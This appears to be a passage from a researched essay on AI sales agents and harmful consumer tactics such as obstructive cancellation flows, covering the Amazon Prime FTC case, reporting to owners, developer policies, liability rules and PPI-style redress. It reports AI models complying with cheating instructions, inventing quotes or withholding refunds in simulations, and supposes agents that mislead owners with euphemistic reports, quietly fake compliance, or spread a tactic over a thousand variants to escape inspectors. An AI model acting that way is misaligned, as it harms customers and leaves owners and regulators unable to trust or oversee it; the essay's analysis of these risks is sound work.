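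Some changes came slowly. Amazon's cancellation flow had a button that read "Cancel My Benefits" but didn't cancel anything. In 2021, after the European Commission raised concerns, Amazon changed the label to "Continue to Cancel". American customers didn't get the new label until October 2022, more than three years after the meeting on signup frustration. Amazon replaced its American checkout flow the same month, and in March 2023 it shortened the cancellation flow in response to regulators.

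The FTC alleged that Amazon executives slowed or rejected proposals for simpler cancellation because the changes would reduce subscription revenue. The law firm Willkie (2025) also notes an allegation that employees had asked for fixes. According to another law firm, Katten, an FTC trial lawyer said that Prime sign-ups dropped whenever Amazon stopped the disputed practices, and that the company then quickly resumed them.

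Several Amazon employees, however, testified that only a few customers had joined by accident. The company had a "Shopper Frustration" team, which its leaders supported, and the three executives testified that they worked constantly to improve the customer experience. None of them thought the sign-up or cancellation pages were deceptive. According to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington (2024), the defendants had also argued earlier that neither Amazon nor the executives knew about the violations of subscription law. That could be true even if they knew customers were joining by mistake.

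The judge thought the evidence against Lindsay and Ghani was strong enough to make them personally responsible if Amazon was found to have broken the law. He noted that nothing in the record supported their later testimony that they hadn't intended to break it. He left Grandinetti's case for the jury, partly because Prime didn't report to him until 2021. The case settled eight days later, so no jury decided whether the FTC was right about the executives' motives.

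The record is evidence against the idea that principals reject a harmful tactic once they know about it. Some descriptions of the problem were mild, such as "signup frustration", but one called it "an unspoken cancer". The managers may have lacked a proposal that they had to accept or refuse and that stated how many people would be affected. Leaving a known problem alone is easier than signing a page that reads "this will enrol 10,000 people a month who don't want to join".

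### What the agent should report

The agent should report every contested tactic to its principal before using it on customers. The report has to cover what customers see, what they believe, what they lose and how many of them lose it. It should also mention any less harmful alternative.

For tactic B, the agent could write this to the owner:

> I propose a conversational retention experience that re-engages at-risk members at the moment of decision. It should save 40% of them, worth $288,000 from each month's requests.

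Every figure is correct. The owner could approve it in ten seconds and still not know that the members in question had asked to leave. A plain report would look like this:

| Question | Plain report on tactic B |
|---|---|
| What will customers see? | A long chat in place of the cancel button. I made it long so that some people would give up. |
| What will they believe? | At first, that the chat is the quickest way to cancel. Some will leave it thinking they have cancelled. |
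| What will they lose? | $144 each, for three more months of a service they tried to leave. |
| How many? | 2,000 of the 5,000 people who ask each month. A survey suggests that about 200 will be glad they stayed. The other 1,800 will pay $259,200 between them. |
| Who else does it affect? | The 3,000 people who finish the chat, who will spend about 20 minutes each on it. |
| Would it work if customers understood it? | No. |
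| What else could we do? | Keep the cancel button and make one honest offer beside it. We would earn far less. |

The short version hides the harm in several ordinary ways. It mentions members but not that they were trying to cancel. "Save" implies that the firm rescued the customer. It gives the 40% without the number of people, and the revenue without saying that it comes from those who gave up. Amazon's staff likewise used milder and harsher names for the same problem. According to Willkie, they often wrote of "accidental" sign-ups, while the FTC's term was "Nonconsensual Enrollment".

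Giving the report to someone who has nothing to do with the proposal is a better check than banning particular words, because an agent can get around a ban by finding other words. The reader is asked what will happen to a customer who clicks "cancel". If they can't answer, or they get the number of people affected wrong, the agent has to rewrite the report.

An agent arguing for its own plan could also steer its owner, as the chatbots steered the e-book shoppers. The software should therefore send the report as a form with fixed questions, and fill in the figures from the firm's records where it can. The agent can add its case for the tactic underneath.

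### Who has to see it

A report doesn't protect anyone if the person who receives it can't stop the tactic or doesn't want to. At the fitness service, the owner can read everything. In a larger firm, the reader should have the power to refuse the tactic, and at least one reader should be responsible for complaints and refunds instead of sales. Leaders at Wells Fargo kept their sales goals despite years of warnings, so a copy should also go to someone outside the chain of managers whose results depend on the tactic, such as an independent director.

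A few rules would keep the process honest:

- Silence means no. The agent doesn't start a tactic because nobody objected within a week.
- The reader answers in a sentence of their own, such as "Yes, charge these people for three more months". A one-click approval is too easy to give without reading.
- The firm keeps the report and the answer together, so that nobody can later claim to have approved something milder.
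- After a refusal, the agent can't propose the tactic again under a new name or to a different manager. It can return to the question only if the facts have changed.
- The agent reports again if the results differ from the forecast. If 3,000 people gave up on cancelling instead of 2,000, the owner approved something smaller than what happened.

If an agent tests twenty ideas a week and asks its owner about all of them, the owner will soon approve everything without reading it. Routine changes, such as a new photograph on the home page, need no report. Similar proposals can go into one weekly batch, as long as the agent doesn't bury the worst one among a dozen harmless ones.

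### If the principal says yes

Suppose the owner reads the plain report on tactic B and approves the tactic. The agent now has the owner's informed approval, and its mandate clearly covers the tactic. People disagree about what the agent should do next.

On one view, the agent should obey any lawful instruction. The owner is entitled to run the business, and a legislature or court has more right than a piece of software to decide what sellers may do. A firm also needs to predict what its agent will do. But the law on contested tactics is often unclear until a court rules, which can be years after customers have paid.

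A fully obedient AI agent would also remove a check that human staff sometimes provide. Köbis and colleagues paid 975 people to act as agents and follow their principals' instructions. When told to cheat fully, these people were much more likely than the AI models to refuse and report honestly. Llama 3.3 complied with 79% of these requests, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 98%.

All four models are old by the standards of late 2026, so current ones may behave differently. In further tests, adding an outright ban on misreporting die rolls to the end of the principal's instructions worked better than a general reminder about fairness and integrity, though such a ban works only if someone has anticipated the particular lie.

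Alternatively, the agent could refuse anything that wrongs the customer, whatever the owner wants. The owner can accept a risk to the firm, but can't consent to a loss on customers' behalf. However, it is hard to decide what counts as a wrong. A strict agent could refuse to write ordinary advertising, and since many firms use the same few models, one developer's opinion could limit thousands of lawful businesses.

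A conscientious employee often objects to a mild case and then does the work, but refuses a serious one. An agent could treat a case as mild if the customer's loss is small, visible and easy to undo. Suppose the owner wants the single retention offer on a separate screen, just before the cancel button. Each departing customer then has to click once more, so the agent can object once and then build the screen.

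Under any of these positions, the agent would refuse tactics A and C because both mislead customers about facts. The positions differ on the other cases.

| Request | Obey within the law | Refuse what wrongs the customer | Object, but comply in mild cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactic B | Refuses where a rule clearly bans it, as in New York City; may comply elsewhere | Refuses | Refuses, because the loss is large and customers may not notice it |
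| Tactic D | Complies | Refuses to target customers who show signs of harm | Objects, then offers extras only to the other customers |
| One offer on a separate screen before cancelling | Complies | Probably complies | Objects once, then complies |

The middle position suits a sales agent best. It leaves the owner in charge of most decisions and protects customers from the losses that are largest and hardest for them to prevent. Its weakness is that the agent decides what is mild, so the owner and the developer should both be able to see the cases it classifies that way.

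### What the developers allow

The companies that make the models already limit what a business can order. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026 to set out how its Claude models should behave, allows a business to restrict Claude's help but not to turn Claude against users. A fitness service could tell Claude to discuss only its own plans, but it could not have Claude manipulate customers against their interests through false urgency, threats or emotional appeals, or help it break consumer protection law. Claude should also tell users what it can't help with, so they can look elsewhere. A Claude agent with no power to cancel subscriptions should therefore tell the customer so immediately, which would defeat much of tactic B.

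Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that OpenAI sets boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. The five values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI defines human agency as people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, which tactic B would deliberately weaken. According to Mowshowitz, the update left the Spec's "red line" principles unchanged. In the 2025 edition, these included a commitment not to allow targeted or large-scale manipulation. OpenAI has also added that a model shouldn't get round a ban by delegating the task, so an agent couldn't have another agent write the cancellation chat.

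The update may also have weakened one protection. OpenAI's models must control and report the side effects of their actions, and a customer's unwanted payments could count as a side effect of raising revenue. Previously only OpenAI could change this rule, but now a user can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though it may make little practical difference.

He also contrasts OpenAI's reliance on rules with Anthropic's emphasis on character. A business can more easily predict what a rule forbids, but a model with good character may be better at recognising a harmful tactic that no rule describes. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* accepts that the company's models also need judgement for situations their instructions don't address. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they teach a model little about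 hard cases such as tactic D.

None of this guarantees how a model will behave. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, and in Andon Labs' simulations several Claude models invented quotes or refused refunds to make more money. An owner should test the agent by telling it to use tactic B on fictional customers and seeing whether it refuses.

An agent that refuses should do so openly. If it pretends to comply and then builds a chat that quietly cancels everyone, it has deceived its owner, who can no longer tell what the system is doing. The owner should be free to overrule the agent by building the chat without it. This limits the protection refusal gives, but the owner would then have to write the obstructive messages or ask another person to, and the die-roll experiments suggest that fewer people will do something dishonest when they have to spell it out.

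For tactic B, the agent could reply, "I won't run this, because about 1,800 people a month would pay for something they tried to cancel. I can add one honest offer beside the cancel button today." If 200 people a month took three more months at $30, the offer would bring in $18,000 instead of $288,000, and the agent should tell the owner that too.

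## Who is liable when an AI agent devises the tactic

Suppose the fitness service's agent never sends the owner a report on tactic B. It replaces the cancel button with the long chat, and the owner finds out three months later from a regulator's letter. Nobody at the firm ordered the tactic or knew about it. The firm would still almost certainly be liable. It is less certain who else would have to pay, and whether it would help the owner to have been careful.

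### Employees and tools

An employer is generally liable for wrongs its staff commit in the course of their work, even wrongs it had forbidden. Wells Fargo paid billions over fake accounts its staff had opened, although its rules banned them. A similar principle covers people a firm authorises to act for it, whom lawyers also call agents.

An AI agent is neither an employee nor an agent in this legal sense, because software isn't a person. Courts are more likely to treat it as a tool, which makes its actions the firm's own. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson took this view at a Reuters event in September 2026. He criticised companies for describing AI agents as if they were people in order to avoid blame (Zweifel-Keegan, *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*), and said businesses that use agents can't abdicate responsibility when something goes wrong (PYMNTS, *FTC Chair Says Companies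 Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions*, 2026).

The choice between the two approaches could matter in unusual cases. An employer can sometimes escape liability if an employee was acting for private reasons, for example when a driver causes a crash on a personal detour. That exception would not help the fitness service much, since its agent used tactic B to earn the revenue the owner had asked for.

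### Laws that don't depend on intent

Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) sets out the American test for deception, which doesn't require intent. The unfairness test doesn't either, so Orkin's good faith didn't protect the company. A countdown timer that restarts therefore breaks the law even if the owner has never seen it.

Intent and knowledge matter more for some penalties. The FTC can collect a civil penalty from a firm that broke an FTC rule or ROSCA, the subscription law, only if it shows that the firm knew the practice was unlawful or that the circumstances made this plain. After Amazon's $2.5 billion settlement, a subscription business would struggle to claim ignorance.

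Fraud generally requires someone who knew a statement was false or didn't care whether it was true. The agent's written reasoning might show that the timer's deadline was invented, but it's legally unsettled whether that means the firm knew. Computer crime law has the same gap. Zweifel-Keegan reports that Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, told a Senate hearing that hacking laws, which require intentional access, are poorly suited to autonomous agents.

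### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A customer can also sue without waiting for a regulator. The best-known case is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim in British Columbia. After a grandmother's death in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that said the airline did not accept applications after travel. Moffatt bought full-price flights between Vancouver and Toronto and applied within a week. An Air Canada employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline refused the refund.

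Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation and had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was inaccurate or misleading, that the airline had been careless, that relying on the statement was reasonable, and that this reliance had caused a loss. The tribunal held that the duty arose from the ordinary relationship between a business and its customer.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

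The link to the correct page didn't help Air Canada either. The airline couldn't explain why that page deserved more trust than the chatbot, or why customers should check one part of its website against another. It also relied on its contract terms without producing them. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

*Moffatt v Air Canada* is often cited for more than it decided. It is a small-claims decision, so it doesn't bind other courts. *A Word of Caution*, a commentary by the law firm McMillan, notes that the decision leaves it unclear whether the chatbot used AI. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot*, describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Because the claim depended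 on carelessness, a firm with good records of testing and review might have defeated it.

A business cannot defend a contract claim by showing that it took care. If the fitness service's agent promises that a customer's price will stay at $48 for two years, and the customer joins on that basis, the service may have to keep the promise. A customer who tricks the agent into offering free membership for life would have a weaker case.

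Neither claim fits tactic B well. If every message in the cancellation chat is true, the customer has no false statement to sue over and may have no broken promise either. Each customer also loses only $144, while Moffatt waited 15 months for C$812. People who gave up on cancelling would mostly depend on a regulator or on lawyers willing to bring a class action.

### The CMA's guidance on AI agents

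*Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, published by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) on 9 March 2026, tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent's actions in the same way as for an employee's, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. The usual penalties for breaking consumer law apply, including fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover.

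Before launch, the CMA expects a firm to:

- work out what the agent will do and how that could affect customers;
- give it the data and prompts it needs to respect cancellation and refund rights, obtain any consent the law requires, and avoid misleading people through what it says or leaves out;
- test it and fix the problems that the tests reveal;
- check that any outside supplier has taken these steps;
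- tell customers that they are dealing with AI if this could affect their decisions, without exaggerating what the AI can do.

After launch, the firm should check regularly that the agent behaves as intended and complies with the law. Someone with appropriate experience should review its marketing, refund decisions and conversations with customers. If something goes wrong, the firm should correct the prompts or workflow quickly, especially if the agent reaches many people or vulnerable customers.

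The CMA's examples cover three of the four tactics. Advertised prices must include all unavoidable charges (tactic A), firms must not make it difficult for customers to exercise their rights (tactic B), and offers must be genuine (tactic C). But the guidance gives no figures for how many conversations firms should read or how quickly they must make corrections. It also suggests A/B testing for evaluating agents, and tactic B would have come out ahead in a test that counted only revenue.

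### California's ban on one defence

California has barred the defence that Air Canada seemed to be making. Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added the section, which took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, labour unions supported the bill, while the state's chamber of commerce and TechNet, a technology industry group, opposed it.

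The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". It doesn't create a new right to sue, and customers still have to prove their case. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, whether they could have foreseen the harm, and how much others were at fault.

A firm can't argue that the agent acted alone, but it may still be able to argue that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do. The fitness service would find this hard to argue, because obstructive cancellation is a well-known tactic and published tests show agents withholding refunds when told to make money. The argument would be stronger for a tactic that nobody had seen before.

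A second California law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Businesses with more than $500 million in revenue will have 15 minutes to connect a customer with a person or book a callback, and could pay up to $5,000 per violation, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). The fitness service earns far too little for the law to cover it.

### What the FTC has done about AI sales tools

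The FTC's recent cases on AI in selling mostly concern companies that lied about the AI. Air AI sold "conversational AI" that it said could replace human customer service staff. The FTC accused it of deceiving small businesses about earnings and refunds. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 over false claims about an AI marketing service called "Active Listening". The buyers in these cases were businesses that wanted to use AI to sell. None of the cases involved an agent that invented its own way to mislead consumers.

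In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which a company that secretly distorts an AI system's answers may be deceiving its customers. The proposal is aimed at distortion that serves ideological objectives. The same reasoning could apply to a chatbot that presents itself as neutral while steering people to sponsored products, but the FTC hasn't proposed to use it that way.

The FTC's investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI is only loosely connected to sales tactics. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that an agency spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, reports that the demands cover security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. The FTC's powers also cover how companies charge and whether they mislead users,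 but so far the reports describe an inquiry into the developers' own conduct, not into how their business customers sell.

### Who else may have to pay

#### The supplier and the model developer

The fitness service may have bought its agent from a supplier that built it on another company's model. The FTC's treatment of Rytr, an AI writing tool that could produce fake customer reviews, gives some idea of when it would pursue either company. The FTC imposed an order on Rytr in 2024 and set it aside in December 2025. In *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*, Mufarrige (2026), who runs the FTC's consumer protection bureau, explained that the original case hadn't alleged that Rytr provided deceptive marketing materials or an inherently deceptive product. It also hadn't alleged that Rytr knew, or had reason to know, that a user would break the law.

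A supplier that sells a ready-made script for wearing down customers who try to leave could meet the first of these conditions, and a supplier that ignores repeated complaints about its agent could meet the last. Mufarrige cites a 1963 case in which a court upheld an order against Waltham Watch, which knew from complaints that licensees of its trademark were using the name to deceive people.

The developer of a general-purpose model is further removed from the tactic, and on this reasoning the FTC would probably not pursue it over one customer's cancellation chat. But the agency reversed itself on Rytr after a change of leadership and could reverse itself again. California's law also covers developers, and a court there could divide the blame among several defendants.

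#### Managers

Owners and managers can be personally liable. The FTC sued Air AI's three owners along with the company, and the settlement bans the operators from selling business opportunities. The *Wiley Consumer Protection Download* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, reports that the FTC, Utah and Nevada sued a contact lens retailer and its owner in October 2026 over hidden fees and subscription cancellation.

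American courts usually require some knowledge of the deception before they make an individual repay customers under the FTC Act. In the Cyberspace case, the Ninth Circuit accepted that reckless indifference to the truth was enough, as was suspecting fraud and deliberately avoiding confirmation. An owner who never suspected anything might therefore escape personal liability even though the company had to pay, but this would be harder for an owner who saw cancellations fall by 40% and chose not to ask why.

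### How contracts shift the cost

The fitness service can ask its supplier for an indemnity, which is a promise to cover certain losses. Software contracts often cap indemnities at the fees paid over the previous year. If the service pays $5,000 a month, the cap would be $60,000. Refunding everyone who gave up during three months of tactic B would cost $864,000 (6,000 people at $144 each), so the service would bear at least $804,000. Some courts also refuse to let a firm pass on a fine.

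An indemnity is worth no more than the supplier can pay. The order against Air AI includes an $18 million judgment, but the FTC suspended most of it because the company and its operators couldn't pay, leaving $50,000 for customers.

These contracts only divide the cost between businesses, so a customer or regulator can still pursue the fitness service. The supplier will argue that the instruction to "raise revenue" caused the problem, while the service will blame the agent's design. Before signing, the owner should ask for access to the agent's logs, notice before the supplier changes the model, and a higher liability cap for any sales tactic the supplier built in.

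### Will liability deter?

A firm that cares only about money will compare what a tactic earns with what it would cost if a regulator found it, multiplied by the chance of being caught. Over a year, tactic B would bring in about $3.46 million. If the CMA caught the service, imposed the maximum fine of $5.76 million and ordered full refunds, the cost would be $9.22 million, so the tactic would be profitable if the chance of being caught were below 37.5%. With the 40% discount on fines that the CMA gave firms for settling early, the break-even chance would rise to 50%.

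The real chance is probably much lower, since few firms ever face a CMA case. The calculation leaves out legal costs, bad publicity and the owner's conscience, all of which make the tactic less attractive.

An AI agent can also make detection harder. A slow cancellation page is the same for everyone, so complaints match and an inspector can take a screenshot of it. An agent could instead write a thousand variants of a cancellation chat and use each on five of the month's 5,000 departing customers. If two of the five gave up trying to cancel, each variant would earn $288. An inspector who made one test cancellation would see only one variant, perhaps a harmless one, and no two complaints would describe the same conversation.

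With any of the variants, two in five cancellation requests would still lead to further charges, which would appear in the firm's payment records. A regulator that demanded those records could find the tactic without reading any chats. The CMA could also extend its AI checks on purchases to cancellations. However, someone has to suspect the firm first.

A company that is liable for its agent's tactics whether or not it knew about them has a reason to find out what the agent is doing. But when a manager's personal liability depends on knowledge, the manager may feel safer not looking. The rule against deliberately avoiding knowledge reduces that temptation, although it is hard to prove why somebody didn't ask a question.

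### Whether care is a defence, and how to show it

| Claim | Does it help to have been careful? |
|---|---|
| FTC case to stop an unfair or deceptive practice | No, though it may affect what the FTC asks for |
| Civil penalty under an FTC rule or ROSCA | Sometimes, because the FTC has to show actual or implied knowledge |
| CMA fine | The guidance offers no such defence, but a quick correction may reduce the fine |
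| UK criminal prosecution for a misleading practice | Yes, if the firm took all reasonable precautions |
| Customer's claim for breach of contract | No |
| Customer's claim for negligent misrepresentation | Yes, because the customer has to prove carelessness |
| Claim against a manager in person | Often, as evidence that the manager neither knew nor avoided knowing |

Ferguson has said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan infers that companies will need permanent logs of who authorised each task, what permissions the agent had and what limits applied. The FTC has not made this a formal requirement. For the fitness service, a useful record would include:

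- every version of the mandate, with its date and author;
- the model in use, and any change the supplier made to it;
- the messages, prices and buttons that each customer saw;
- every variant the agent tested, how many people saw it, and what they did next;
- each complaint and review, with the date of any correction.

The agent should not be able to edit these records. Nobody can read a thousand variants, so the owner should also compare results across all of them, starting with the share of cancellation requests that end in a cancellation.

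Logs can also hurt the firm. If the agent wrote in its plan that the chat was long "so that some people would give up", a regulator can quote it, and the firm will have to explain why nobody read it for three months. But a firm that keeps fewer records may be unable to show that it took care in claims where care affects liability. Destroying records once a case is likely can lead to separate penalties.

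Reading the records early is the better protection. A daily count of completed cancellations would reveal tactic B on its first evening, when about 67 people had given up trying to cancel. The owner could then cancel their subscriptions before the next charge, so none of them would lose money.

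## Putting it right: payment protection insurance and compensation

If a firm discovers a harmful tactic after customers have paid, it has to give the money back. British banks did this after mis-selling payment protection insurance (PPI), in what the FCA calls the largest consumer redress exercise in the UK's history. Mis-selling means selling a product that doesn't suit the buyer or that the seller hasn't properly explained.

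### What PPI was for and how lenders sold it

PPI temporarily covered the repayments on a loan, credit card or mortgage if the borrower lost their job or couldn't work because of illness or an accident. It could be worth having for someone with no savings. Lenders sold most of it between 1990 and 2010, and the FCA's *Payment protection insurance explained* puts the total at up to 64 million policies.

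Many buyers could never have made a successful claim. The Independent reported that policyholders found they couldn't claim because they were self-employed or had a medical condition.

*The impact of PPI mis-selling on the Financial Ombudsman Service* (Thomas, 2016) is a review written for the Ombudsman, a free service that settles disputes between financial firms and their customers. Sellers led some borrowers to believe that payment protection insurance (PPI) was a condition of the loan, and many others didn't know they had bought it. The Ombudsman's *Our approach to Payment Protection Insurance (PPI) mis-sale complaints* lists the "assumed sale", in which the seller added the policy without asking, as a common problem. Some staff earned six times more commission on a loan with PPI than on one without it. Like the quotas at Wells Fargo, this commission rewarded staff whether or not the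 customer could use the product.

With a single-premium policy, the lender added the whole cost to the loan at the start and charged interest on it. According to The Independent, this could add £3,000 to a £7,500 loan. Insurers paid out only 14% of PPI premiums in claims, compared with 54% for home insurance. Much of the rest was commission. Susan Plevin, a borrower whose claim reached the Supreme Court in 2014, had a policy with a £5,780 premium, and nobody told her that 71.8% of it was commission.

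Bank executives' evidence to a parliamentary commission suggested that the industry relied on PPI to keep credit artificially cheap. A lender that gave up PPI would have had to charge more for its loans, just as a hotel in Gabaix and Laibson's model would have to charge more for its rooms if it gave up its profits on extras.

### Why it took so long to stop

The Insurance Ombudsman Bureau, which handled complaints at the time, warned in 1997 that firms were refusing claims because of exclusions they hadn't made clear. The consumer magazine *Which?* raised the same problem a year later. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), the FCA's predecessor, took over regulation of these sales in January 2005 and found poor selling practices within months. By then, firms had sold two-thirds of the policies.

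The early fines were small. Life Insurance International gives two examples, £610,000 for GE Capital Bank in 2007 and £1.085 million for HFC Bank in early 2008. The industry was then collecting about £5 billion a year in premiums, so the two fines together equalled about three hours of its premium income.

The Competition Commission's *PPI — Final Report* (January 2009) concluded that lenders faced little or no competition when they sold PPI to their own borrowers, because few people knew they could buy it elsewhere. The year before, the Commission had provisionally estimated that customers were overpaying by more than £1.4 billion a year, according to *Regulator attacks payment protection insurance sales* by the law firm Pinsent Masons. The Commission decided to ban single-premium policies and to stop lenders from selling PPI within seven days of selling the loan. Barclays appealed. A tribunal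 accepted that competition was weak but told the Commission to consider how much the seven-day ban would inconvenience customers, and the Commission didn't confirm the ban until October 2010, according to Pinsent Masons.

The FSA set standards for handling PPI complaints in August 2010. The banks' trade body challenged them in court, arguing that the regulator was imposing new standards on old sales. The High Court rejected the challenge in April 2011, and the banks gave up in May. Thomas reports that complaints to firms then tripled from about 50,000 to 150,000 a month, partly because of the publicity, and passed 600,000 in May 2012.

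The Plevin ruling gave customers a new ground for complaint, because a large hidden commission could make a loan unfair even if the seller had explained the insurance properly. Under the FCA's rules, firms had to presume that commission above 50% of the premium was unfair and refund the excess. *FCA confirms deadline for PPI complaints* (Reichman) reports that firms also had to write to eligible people whose complaints they had already rejected. The FCA's *PS17/3* set a final deadline of 29 August 2019 for complaints and charged 18 firms for a publicity campaign.

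By April 2020, customers had made 32.4 million complaints and firms had repaid over £38 billion, according to the FCA's announcement of its final report. MacErlean's *Counting the cost, as PPI claims deadline passes* puts the total cost at about £49 billion, including administration.

### How a firm worked out one payment

The Financial Ombudsman Service's *How does the ombudsman approach redress* explains that redress aims to put customers where they would be if they had never bought the policy. Suppose a woman borrows £5,000 over five years at 10% a year, and the lender adds a £1,000 PPI premium to the loan, which raises her monthly payment by £21.25. The lender accepts her complaint five years after she finishes paying.

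| Part of the payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| The premium | £1,000 |
| Loan interest she paid on the premium | £275 |
| 8% a year on each extra payment, for the time she was without the money | about £760 |
| Total | about £2,035 |

The last part, the interest, is large because she has been without each extra payment for almost seven and a half years on average. People often call it statutory interest because English courts add the same 8% to unpaid judgments. It is simple interest, so the lender pays no interest on the interest. If her loan were still running, the lender would also have to reduce the balance.

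Lloyds offered a customer £2,108.02 in compensation for a policy that had cost £849 when he took out a loan in 1999, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service.

For complaints that reach the ombudsman from 2026, the usual interest rate is the Bank of England's average base rate plus one percentage point. The Financial Ombudsman Service (2025) explained that the 8% rate had been unchanged for nearly 25 years while market rates changed. If the base rate had averaged 1%, the woman in the example would receive about £190 in interest instead of £760. The ombudsman kept the 8% rate for late compensation payments so that firms still have a reason to pay promptly.

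### Claims firms, mistaken claims and people who never claimed

Firms mostly compensated people who complained, which created a business for claims management companies. These companies typically took about 25% of the refund, or roughly £509 of the woman's £2,035, though customers could complain themselves for free. They earned £2.17 billion from financial claims in the six years to 2015, mostly from PPI. They prompted many people to claim who might otherwise have received nothing, but customers paid the fees instead of the banks.

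Many claims were poorly prepared, and some came from people who had never bought PPI. The ombudsman set up a team of more than 100 people to handle disputes between customers and firms about whether a policy existed. At times, it decided up to 20% of these cases in the customer's favour. The other claims may still have been honest, because customers forgot what they had bought, changed their names or trusted a claims company's guess, and the banks' own records were often poor.

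Firms also rejected many valid claims. The ombudsman changed the outcome in the customer's favour in 89% of PPI cases in 2009 and 62% in 2014/15. Those figures include cases that firms settled in bulk, so they don't measure exactly how often a firm's first answer was wrong.

Nobody knows how many people missed out on compensation they were owed. The number of complaints was about half the highest estimate of policies sold, but some complaints concerned policies that didn't exist, and lenders hadn't mis-sold every policy. In 2008 the ombudsman unsuccessfully asked the FSA for an approach that didn't depend on complaints. Thomas doubts that such an approach would have worked better, because circumstances varied so much from sale to sale.

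### The motor finance scheme

The FCA has since designed a scheme for car finance that doesn't depend on complaints. Car dealers arrange loans for their customers, and lenders pay them commission. Under some arrangements, a dealer could earn more by raising the customer's interest rate. The FCA banned these arrangements in January 2021, according to the accountants Grant Thornton.

The FCA's *Millions of car finance customers to get payouts this year* (2026) explains the scheme, which covers loans made between April 2007 and November 2024. Lenders must contact people they probably owe money to, even those who never complained. Most payments are the average of two amounts, the commission and an estimate of what the customer overpaid. For loans from April 2014, the estimate assumes a fair interest rate would have been 17% lower, so a borrower who paid 10% should have paid 8.3%. If the commission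 was £600 and the estimated overpayment £1,000, the customer would receive £800 plus interest. The scheme caps about one payment in three so that people don't end up better off than if the lender had treated them fairly.

| | PPI | Motor finance |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives money | Mainly people who complained | Also people whom lenders identify |
| Basis of the payment | What the customer paid because of the policy | Average of commission and estimated loss |
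| Scale | 32.4 million complaints | 12.1 million eligible loans |
| Repayments | Over £38 billion paid | £7.5 billion expected, if 75% of eligible customers claim |

The FCA estimates that dealing with the motor finance complaints through the ombudsman or the courts would cost lenders over £6 billion more than the compensation scheme. Administering the scheme would cost about £1.6 billion, according to Business Quarter's *FCA identifies motor finance calculation errors* (2026).

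The FCA hoped that lenders would compensate millions of people in 2026, but three lenders and the group Consumer Voice challenged the car loan scheme in court. Consumer Voice says the scheme short-changes customers to save lenders money, according to International Adviser's *FCA boss accused of threatening consumer group over £9.1bn car loan scheme*. Since July, the Upper Tribunal has suspended the duties to calculate and pay compensation.

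On 26 November 2026, the FCA admitted that it had miscategorised some loans when it calculated the 17% figure. Wraight (2026), in *FCA admits motor finance categorisation errors*, reports that the correction should change payments by less than £10 on average, but the FCA asked Barclays to pause its settlement offers. The tribunal will hear the case from 16 February to 3 March 2027, and the FCA has told lenders to plan for the possibility of no scheme.

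Customers who accept an early offer give up any further claim (Wraight, 2026, *FCA backs early car finance offers that match scheme, with acceptance final*).

### If the fitness service has to pay customers back

A firm that compensates its own customers can move faster, since it doesn't need a formula that a whole industry will accept. Suppose the owner discovers tactic B at the end of its third month. By then, 6,000 people have given up on cancelling, 2,000 in each month. The first group has made three unwanted payments, the second two and the third one. The service has taken $576,000 from them in total.

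1. **Stop the tactic and the charges.** The owner should restore the cancel button, take the agent off customer chats and end the 6,000 subscriptions, with a link for anyone who wants to rejoin. Doing this before the next billing date prevents another $288,000 of the payments the agent had forecast.
2. **Keep the records.** Someone should copy the chats, the agent's plans and the payment data to storage that the agent can't edit, and switch off automatic deletion. In the Lloyds case, the bank said the customer had settled his loan in 2002, while he said he had paid for PPI for 15 years.
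3. **Find everyone affected.** The search should start from requests to cancel and pick out every customer whose next payment still went through, including those who cancelled later. Starting from complaints would miss most of them. A person who had no part in the tactic should then check a random sample of customers who aren't on the list.
4. **Pay without waiting for complaints.** The service should refund the cards it charged and explain why in a short email with no sales message. Customers shouldn't have to apply or give up other claims. At 8%, the interest on the first group's $144 is only about $2, so the owner could add a fixed sum for their trouble. Roughly 600 of the 6,000 may have been glad they stayed. Refunding them too costs about $57,600 and spares everyone else from having to prove that they wanted to leave.
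5. **Change the mandate.** The new one should forbid the tactic and anything that has the same effect. The owner should also subtract the $576,000 from the agent's results and from any target or bonus based on them. Before the agent talks to customers again, it should have to handle cancellations from fictional ones.

The owner should take legal advice on whether to tell a regulator, but doesn't need to wait for it before stopping the charges.

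### What AI makes easier and harder

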